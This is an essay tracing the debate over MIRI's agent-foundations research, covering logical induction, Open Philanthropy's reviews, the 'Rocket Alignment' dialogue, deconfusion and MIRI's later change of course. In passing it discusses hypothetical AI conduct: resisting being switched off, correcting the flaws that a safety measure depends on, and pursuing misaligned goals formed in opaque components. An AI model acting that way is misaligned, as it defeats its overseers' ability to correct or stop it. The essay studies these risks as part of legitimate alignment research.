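The first adviser also saw an easier way around the Löbian obstacle. An agent could start with a formal system strong enough to approve, say, a thousand generations of successors, with each generation able to approve one fewer than the last. Soares agreed that this helps in a sense, but said MIRI wasn't planning to build such agents and was treating the paradox as a symptom of something missing from current models of reasoning. He wrote that MIRI mostly looked for problems that would remain even with enormous computing power, rather than working backwards from an imagined disaster. It chose among these problems by mathematical intuition, which he had found very hard to convey, so his answer left Open Philanthropy with little it could check.

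### Right eventually, or safe now?

The adviser who reviewed "Inductive coherence" objected that its guarantees describe what a system will do given enough time, whereas a real system computes for a while and then acts. When it acts, an inductively coherent system might be certain of something it hasn't proved, as long as more computing would have corrected the mistake. Conversely, a system could miss a whole class of patterns and still be perfectly safe if it was well calibrated and expressed its uncertainty.

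An outside reviewer added that someone who needs a probability quickly can't tell how far it is from its final value, and suspected that no algorithm could calculate the difference. The same is true of logical induction. The algorithm under review also takes double-exponential time. Its number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which has 309 digits when n = 10. A reviewer of the paper on delays thought it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited.

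Soares replied that MIRI wasn't looking for practical algorithms. The existing ideals, such as Solomonoff induction, can't be computed at all, so he counted even a method that took double-exponential time as progress. On calibration, he agreed that insisting on a perfect method can get in the way of a good one, and said that MIRI was using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning. Neither reply really answers the objection, because filling a gap in the theory makes a system safer only if it affects what the system does in the time it has.

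The adviser's example of more promising research was double Q-learning. In ordinary Q-learning, a program estimates the value of each action it could take and treats the highest estimate as the value of its situation. That value tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, but each estimate is equally likely to come out as +1 or −1. The higher of the two is +1 three times out of four, so the program's estimate of its situation averages 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two separate sets of estimates, and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it. In this example, that brings the average down to the correct value of 0. An AI that reasons might be overconfident in a similar way, and researchers had found this fault in a working system and fixed it.

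The same adviser thought that stronger results of MIRI's kind would come easily from studying real systems. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, in effect estimates the probability that it can win from a given position. If it can win from one position, it can also win from any position that lets it move there, and its estimates should reflect this. The adviser was fairly certain that the estimates would become more coherent in this way with more search and training.

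Soares agreed that work like double Q-learning was worthwhile, but expected machine learning researchers to do it anyway, so MIRI would add less there. The agenda likewise judges whether a topic is uncrowded by whether others would work on it anyway. This is a sensible way to divide up the work, but it doesn't show that a neglected problem matters.

### Choosing an action as a problem of logical uncertainty

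The advisers often had to guess why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. One guess was that agents able to rewrite themselves would eventually follow a good theory of reasoning under limited resources, so it would be safer to start with agents that already did. Soares found this plausible but worried more that a safety measure that relies on a flaw in an advanced AI's thinking may not last, because the AI has reason to correct such flaws.

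After talking to the other reviewers, the same adviser worked out a more interesting case for the research. If the truth is among a learner's hypotheses, unfamiliar situations are much less dangerous, because the learner only has to find out which hypothesis is right. Designers could try to ensure this by giving the learner an enormous range of hypotheses. But it couldn't compute everything they imply, so it would have to take shortcuts. A theory of logical uncertainty might help determine how far to trust those shortcuts. The adviser remained uneasy, since even an enormous range can miss the truth in some subtle way, and preferred to assume that designers will get something wrong and to build systems that can cope with the mistake. Still, the adviser thought it worthwhile for someone to explore MIRI's approach.

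Soares gave a broader reason of his own, that the "whole AI problem can be thought of as a particular logical uncertainty problem". Let f be a function that takes an action the AI might perform next and returns a number for how good the universe would be if it did so. To choose well, the AI must find an action for which f is large. It can't calculate f for every action, so even if it knows exactly what f is, it has to guess which actions score well. Soares wanted a theory of logical uncertainty for this search, and a decision theory to settle what "if it did so" means. He worried that nobody knew how to do either properly, even in principle. He also treated ordinary uncertainty about the physical world as uncertainty about what the laws of physics entail, combined with uncertainty about where in the universe one is.

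This argument restates the task without showing that solving it requires a theory. The same description fits a driver who wants the shortest round trip through 50 towns. It is easy to add up the length of a given route, but there are about 3 × 10⁶² routes, far too many to check. Computers still find very good routes, using methods that nobody derived from a theory of logical uncertainty. The argument also takes f as given. Much of alignment is getting the right idea of "good" into f, and maximising the wrong function more effectively would only make things worse.

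### What the disagreement came down to

Soares suspected that the main disagreement wasn't about the technical points. Neither he nor the advisers expected the makers of the first smarter-than-human systems to have a principled understanding of how those systems reason, unless something changed. But he thought such systems would be much harder to align without that understanding. He was also more hopeful than the advisers that basic research could change which kind of AI comes first, through a shift as large as the one from expert systems to deep learning.

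MIRI's case requires both that people can't align AI well enough without a theory of logical uncertainty and that research can change the direction of the field. If the first claim is wrong, the theory is helpful but unnecessary. If the second is wrong, the theory may describe systems that nobody builds. Reviews of individual papers couldn't settle either question.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. In its grant notice, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that a large part of the reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom the field generally regards as outstanding. It now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable, but on balance its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical.

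### Dewey's estimate

Dewey published his own assessment of highly reliable agent design in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write down a detailed case for it, and had fallen back on a simple one:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact, and beyond some point people may be unable to intervene.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
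3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.
4. The right way to avoid catastrophe is therefore to start with such an account.

Dewey saw this as an argument for basic science, which has often uncovered important truths that nobody could have predicted, as in the work of Faraday and Turing. The argument does not depend on a particular failure that a theory of logical uncertainty would prevent.

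He thought this research, once mature, had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance when he allowed for other research. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms for reasoning to explain or fix a problem in an AI system. Neither Solomonoff induction nor AIXI, an ideal agent that adds decision-making to it, had served that purpose. Few AI researchers supported the work, and he didn't think poor communication fully explained this, because some researchers strongly supported other topics MIRI had proposed.

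The drop from 20% to 10% came from an alternative, based largely on Christiano's ideas, in which people train an AI to reason in ways that they demonstrate or approve. Such an AI could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. Dewey also hoped that such systems could learn to recognise unfamiliar situations and check with people before acting. If a lack of theory did cause trouble, he expected some informative failures before AI became powerful enough for failures to be disastrous.

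Still, he thought 10% justified some support, especially as few others would fund the work. He wanted enough of it to continue that people could find out if he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for that.

Soares called Dewey's reconstruction decent but amended the third step. He was thinking of early choices that seem small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still a major source of security holes decades later. He also thought the most likely failures were that a team couldn't build general AI at all, or that it could easily see its system was misaligned but couldn't fix it in a reasonable time. This second case changes the argument somewhat, because testing does reveal the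 problem, and theory matters because the team doesn't know what to do about it.

Soares also said that MIRI was working on logical uncertainty because he thought an AI's makers would need a broad understanding of its reasoning to direct it at the right goals. He said the work wasn't meant to prevent some specific accident. He again cited Bayesian probability and Pearl's work as precedents, and he thought AIXI had added little to ideas the field already used.

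One reader objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that it was concrete enough to criticise, and that many of its problems would come up for MIRI too. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems like those of machine learning. If so, even with a theory of ideal reasoning, MIRI would still face the difficulty of trusting a system that has learned from experience.

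### Taylor's account of the motives

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher, wrote up the motives for the work in early 2017 (MIRI, *February 2017 Newsletter*). She distinguished reasoning that an AI's designers understand from reasoning that arises inside parts they don't. AlphaGo's designers, for example, understand the search through possible moves and the training method, but not how the network rates a move.

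Taylor argued that the first AI systems able to decide humanity's future will be good at planning towards goals. Taylor also argued that, by default, this planning will arise in parts of the systems that nobody understands, and will probably come with goals that don't match human interests. MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning and have people build AI around it, so that the planning would happen where designers could see it. Taylor admitted that nobody had clearly argued that topics such as decision theory were the right way to find this core, and that MIRI's choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to defend explicitly.

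In the discussion that followed, Soares repeated that people could probably build a highly capable AI without understanding good reasoning, and said he would be less worried if they couldn't.

### What AI mathematics shows

The advisers were right about how capable systems would reason. AI systems now prove hard theorems, and to find a proof they have to judge which intermediate claims are probably true and which approaches are worth trying. They learned this reasoning under logical uncertainty through training, without an explicit theory from their designers. Taylor had already written in 2017 that AlphaGo's search method handled part of the problem without a full theory behind it. People clearly don't need the theory to build a capable reasoner. Soares had never said they did, but his hope that basic research would lead to a different kind of AI first now seems much less likely to be fulfilled.

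Some people who worked on these problems have reached a similar conclusion. In the discussion of *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor to the field wrote that agent foundations has little connection to aligning the AI people are now developing, and called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy". Another commenter doubted that intelligence is simple enough to be described by a theory like those in physics. The reply was that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, and that a subject nobody understands is hard to distinguish from one that really is messy. This is a reason to keep looking for a theory, but not a reason to expect one in time.

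Success in mathematics is much weaker evidence that a system's guesses can be trusted. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody has to trust the guesswork that produced it. If the system guesses badly, it wastes time or finds nothing. But a company has no such way to check whether a proposed change to an AI will leave it honest, and a bad guess there may do damage before anyone notices.

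A list of proved theorems also doesn't show whether a system is well calibrated about claims it can't prove. Only a calibration test on open conjectures could show that. Good results on such a test would support the adviser's suggestion that a calibrated system can be safe without being a perfect reasoner.

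## 2018 and after: the deconfusion defence and its fate

Open Philanthropy's advisers had asked how theorems about the long run could make a real system safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder and senior researcher, had offered an answer of sorts before the reviews began. He wrote in a 2016 email, which Soares attached to his comments on the reviews, that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity".

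Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. At first, people joke that they want AIs to have one, but that it might be dangerous to be the person holding it. Then somebody recognizes an open problem in the joke, which is how to give an AI goals that leave it indifferent to whether people switch it off. Later, somebody solves this on paper for an AI with unlimited computing power, and much later somebody finds a version that works with real machine learning. Stuart Armstrong's first proposal for such goals failed completely. Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because a student who has seen it knows there is a problem to solve.

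Yudkowsky expected the techniques that end up in a safe AI to have very simple cores, which take three paragraphs to explain and look obvious afterwards. He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still "flailing around", and he didn't expect the complicated parts to carry over to real AIs. By that standard, the valuable part of logical induction is the idea that no efficient trader can make unlimited profit by betting against a good reasoner's probabilities. The algorithm and most of the theorems matter much less. But if failed proposals and ideas that any reviewer could have thought of both count as progress, outsiders will find it hard to tell when there has been none.

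### Rockets without calculus

In October 2018 MIRI published "The Rocket Alignment Problem", a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky tried to explain this way of working. It is set in a world that has aircraft and crude rockets but neither calculus nor Newton's mechanics. Beth works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, and Alfonso is a sceptic who thinks a pilot can simply aim at the Moon and steer.

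Beth's institute studies "tiling positions", the problem of firing a cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. The name plays on "tiling agents", MIRI's term for agents that build successors with the same important properties. Beth knows, as Alfonso points out, that nobody will reach the Moon by cannon. She works on cannonballs because people have had mathematics for them since the sixteenth century. Nobody in her world can even prove that a real rocket, with changing thrust and air resistance, won't fly around the Earth in a square.

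Newton's physics explains what Beth is missing. A cannonball fired horizontally falls about 4.9 metres in the first second. If it travels at 7.9 kilometres per second, the Earth's surface curves away beneath it by the same 4.9 metres, so the ball keeps falling without getting closer to the ground. Anyone who understands this is close to understanding why the Earth doesn't fall into the Sun, which nobody in Beth's world can explain.

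Beth calls the counterpart of logical uncertainty "logical undiscreteness". Her colleagues keep needing to work out a rocket's position from its acceleration, and they don't know how. Suppose a rocket starts from rest and gains 2 metres per second of speed every second for ten seconds. If we treat its speed as fixed during each second, it travels 90 metres. With steps of a tenth of a second we get 99 metres, with hundredths 99.9, and the total approaches 100 as the steps shrink. Alfonso can't imagine a pilot missing the Moon because the steps were too large. Beth replies that he is looking for too direct a link between the mathematics and a rocket design. The same problem had blocked her colleagues in several places, so they began to study it separately. MIRI had said something similar about logical uncertainty, which had come up in its work on world models, decision theory and successors.

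### What failure on an easy problem shows

Beth argues that anyone who could plot a course to a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy. Since nobody can solve it, she concludes that nobody is ready to plot a Moon landing and that better fins won't help. In the AI version, anyone who knew how to point a smarter-than-human mind at a chosen goal would presumably find it easy to say how an ideal reasoner should treat an unproved conjecture.

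Solving the easy problem won't necessarily get anyone to the Moon, and Beth admits that nobody can know in advance which questions will turn out to matter. Her first premise is also much more plausible for rockets, where the same laws govern cannonballs and Moon flights, than for technology in general. James Watt was building good steam engines about half a century before Sadi Carnot worked out how efficient an ideal heat engine could be, so he could build the real thing without having the answer to the simplified problem. However, early boilers sometimes exploded, and engineers could learn from the explosions.

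Alfonso suspects that Beth wants mathematical certainty. She replies that no theorem will ever make her feel reassured about rockets. She is trying to get past a roughly zero chance of success, not to raise a 99% chance to 100%. If engineers know that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, they may be able to add steering jets and get there in practice. But she gives a plan that merely feels as if it might work about a 0% chance, and even one that seems completely solid perhaps 85%.

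Those numbers depend heavily on whether a pilot can correct a bad course. Beth fears that steering fins will stop working at great heights, so that a rocket on the wrong course can't turn around as an aeroplane can. If people can correct a misaligned AI after they start using it, a rough plan has much better odds than she gives it.

### Infinity before and after Cantor

A month later, Nate Soares explained "deconfusion", MIRI's word for what Beth was after. It means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were at least as confused. By 20, he had learned the concepts that Georg Cantor and others had developed since then.

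For Cantor, two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members. Adding eight new items to the list 1, 2, 3 and so on doesn't change its size, because one can pair the new items with the numbers 1 to 8, and each old number with the number eight places further on. Subtraction has no single answer. Removing every number above 8 leaves eight numbers, but removing only the even numbers leaves infinitely many. So the boy's second question wrongly assumes that "infinity minus infinity" has a definite value. Soares could see this without being a better mathematician than the best of 1700, because other people had since become less confused and he could learn from them.

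Soares thought that ideas such as "optimization" and "aiming" were still poorly understood, as infinity had once been. A Go program seems safe partly because it reasons only about a board, and some dangers seem to arise only when a system reasons about the real world. But Soares couldn't say exactly what reasoning about the real world meant. It can't require a correct physical description of the universe, because ancient humans managed without one. He didn't think such confusion would prevent anyone from building general AI, since evolution had produced human intelligence without any understanding of it. But evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and humans later invented birth control. Soares feared that AI systems would surprise their developers in a similar way.

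Soares made a modest claim for logical inductors, that they give "at least a clue" about why people use words like "probably" in mathematics. The clue matters because AI systems may well reason about mathematics in the same way. He was excited that people could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, which nobody could do a few years earlier, rather than by any particular theorem or algorithm. Soares said logical induction wasn't meant for machine learning researchers to use, and they weren't using it.

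In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that engineers could use as a standard for a particular system's guesswork. The deconfusion defence requires only that the results improve the thinking of the people who design AI, even if no design uses them. That makes the case much harder to refute. The algorithm is impractical and its guarantees come too late to protect a real system, but neither fact matters to this defence if finding the algorithm helped people think more clearly.

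It also makes progress harder to measure. Soares accepted that outsiders would have to judge it mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. His best example from AI was the debate about its risks. In 1998 the debate kept repeating the same arguments, but by 2018 a 14-year-old could avoid much of the confusion by reading Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That is a real gain, but it owes very little to the mathematics of logical uncertainty. Better evidence would be a case where somebody used the theory to catch a mistake about a real system.

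MIRI made outside judgement harder still by deciding to keep most new results private unless it saw a reason to publish them. Soares said he had found a solution to the original tiling agents problem, and that a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." One reason for secrecy was that clearer concepts might speed up AI in general. Soares illustrated this by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces a rounded number with a lower and an upper bound, which shows how large an error might be but doesn't make any calculation faster, so a theory like it would be safe to publish. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. Soares found it quite plausible that MIRI's work would turn out to be more like probability theory.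 That possibility weakens the agenda's claim that the theory would favour alignment in particular.

### Is alignment like a flight to the Moon?

Some readers of the dialogue objected that Yudkowsky had assumed what he needed to show, because calculus really is missing in his invented world and readers know it. A defender replied in the comments that the dialogue illustrates a view without arguing for it. It describes one way the world could be, and people still have to look for evidence about whether they live in that world. This is a fair reply, but it means the dialogue can't persuade anyone who doubts that alignment is missing something like calculus.

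Another reader suggested learning from early flights. After a few spaceplanes had missed the Moon, mathematicians could fit a rough curve to the results in time for the next launch, without a theory of gravity. The defender doubted that basic research could work so quickly. A more serious problem is that the first failed launch might leave no chance for another. One reader rewrote Beth's lines to say that a rocket that missed would destroy the Earth, and complained that Yudkowsky had left out the main reason for solving the problem in advance.

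Even if the last launch is the dangerous one, people can learn from weaker systems before it. One suggestion was to study AIs slightly smarter than people, behind safeguards that only a far smarter AI could break. The behaviour of these AIs may be a poor guide to that of far smarter ones, but MIRI's theory requires a similar extrapolation, from ideal reasoners with unlimited time to real ones that must act by a deadline. Experiments at least start from systems of roughly the kind that people are building.

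The comparison also breaks down because nobody can point to what people want from an AI the way anyone can point to the Moon. With the target in plain sight, a theory of motion supplies much of what a navigator lacks. Beth does answer a related complaint. When Alfonso suggests studying the Moon's surface through telescopes, she says there is no point in choosing a crater while nobody can hit anything at all. That order of work is reasonable if aiming and choosing the target are separate problems, but even a complete theory of logical uncertainty would not help with choosing the target. The real Moon flights also needed more than Newton's laws could provide, including fuels that didn't blow up on the launch pad and materials that could survive extreme heat.

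### Four cases for the same research

People defended highly reliable agent design for different reasons, and critics didn't always attack the reason a given defender had offered. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) distinguished four cases for it, which they called incidental utility, deconfusion, precise specification and prediction.

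Incidental utility is the claim that the research is of some use for safety, even if other work would be more useful. Wei Dai, for example, argued that decision theory helps people see how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI fail. The claim is easy to defend, but it isn't a reason to prioritise the research. The work could also do net harm if it sped up AI capabilities more than safety, a worry Dai gave as a reason he stopped working on decision theory.

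The other three cases are far more ambitious, because each includes the claim that alignment is hopeless without the research. The deconfusion case holds that people must become clearer about minds and agency, but may not need an exact theory. Rice and Manheim attribute this case to several people at MIRI, including Yudkowsky, Soares and Demski. Demski didn't believe there was a "true rationality" to be discovered, and worked on the subject because it was still confusing.

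Precise specification requires a theory exact enough for people to build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Demski expected this to be possible at some point. People would only need to understand the one advanced AI they build. Prediction requires a much broader theory, one that roughly describes what any agent will do, whoever builds it and even if it is an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who made this last case, though John Wentworth, a safety researcher outside MIRI, was working towards such a theory.

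Most of the well-known criticism targets the idea of an exact theory, which is common to the precise specification and prediction cases. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, argued that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise for others to build further layers on them, as engineers do with physics. Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Dewey had observed that even existing exact theories, such as Solomonoff induction, hadn't helped with real systems. Rice and Manheim suggest that Dewey took MIRI to be making the prediction case, but they also say that his argument could be read as an attack on either case.

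Defenders of deconfusion can accept all of this, because they never promised an exact theory. But Shah also objected that without an exact theory, there are too many steps between clearer thinking and a safer AI. This objection applies to logical induction too. Logical induction is an exact theory of an ideal reasoner, but a designer of neural networks could take only an informal lesson from it.

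Richard Ngo, also a safety researcher, argued that work on machine learning can make people less confused as well. This may be the hardest objection to answer, since someone who studies trained networks may clarify a concept and learn about a real system at the same time. Soares had partly answered it in 2018, when he wrote that he thought an AI built on principles like today's would remain too opaque to align, even after major progress in making such systems robust. If he was right, people needed different foundations, which they wouldn't find by studying the existing ones.

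### MIRI changes course

In late 2018 Demski and Garrabrant restated MIRI's theoretical programme under the name "Embedded Agency". It starts from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about. In Soares's summary, such an agent has no sharp boundary with its environment, is smaller than that environment, must reason about itself, and may have parts that work against each other. Logical uncertainty was no longer a main heading. It arises because an agent smaller than its world can't work out everything its model of the world implies. This framing explains better than the 2014 agenda why the topics belong together, but it gives no new support to the claim that a capable agent's makers need a theory first.

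By then MIRI's leaders were more excited about a programme they had begun in 2017. They wanted new foundations for AI that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that this project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the way they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

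This wasn't a verdict on logical uncertainty. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. One was infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, which deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses may all be false, a worry one of Open Philanthropy's advisers had raised in 2016. Demski was also still developing ideas from logical induction. But the failure does count against MIRI's judgement. Soares had said in 2018 that anyone who wasn't excited about logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited about the new work either, so the two programmes depended on much the same intuitions about what was worth doing.

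In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. It now hoped for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. In a poll of most of its researchers the previous autumn, the median forecast was that general AI was nine years away. The *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time. One staff member disagreed in a note to the January announcement, arguing that MIRI's advantage lay more in research and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

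The Agent Foundations team, including Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had come to doubt that this kind of research would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes".

### Too late, or beside the point?

The concern stated in these announcements is that time was running out, which is compatible with thinking the theory essential. Open Philanthropy's advisers had made a different criticism, that the work had little potential to reduce the risk. A long halt to AI development would relieve the time pressure but would not answer the advisers' criticism.

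One commenter on the June announcement therefore asked why MIRI wouldn't keep sponsoring the research that a pause would make time for. A staff member replied that MIRI's leaders "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations to keep supporting it, although the staff member personally thought it was better for the work to exist. So the deadline may not have been the only reason MIRI stopped its support. Another may be that, according to the January announcement, Yudkowsky and Soares believed people should find ways to enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. On that view, even several extra decades might not be enough for today's researchers. But this is a judgement about how difficult alignment is, and doesn't imply that a theory of good reasoning would be irrelevant to it.

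Another supporter of the departing team wanted the research to continue so that it could benefit if AI began to speed up theoretical work. That argument is stronger now that AI systems can prove hard theorems. But proof was only part of the difficulty, because someone also had to decide that "no efficient trader makes unlimited profits" was a good requirement for a reasoner, and checking a proof can't settle that.

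In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Demski planned to keep looking for conditions under which one intelligence can trust another, and still thought confusion about concepts such as human values was the bottleneck in AI safety. But Demski had lost faith in secrecy, which Soares had expected to speed up research by letting people think freely. Demski's impression was that secrecy slowed research down by removing feedback, and it had never been clear what MIRI would do if somebody found something sufficiently good. A year later, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues still held that more realistic theorems about trust would require a theory of logical uncertainty.

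In the discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. We would expect successful deconfusion to have that kind of influence, but confused ideas can be influential too, and the employee didn't mention a system that the work had made safer.
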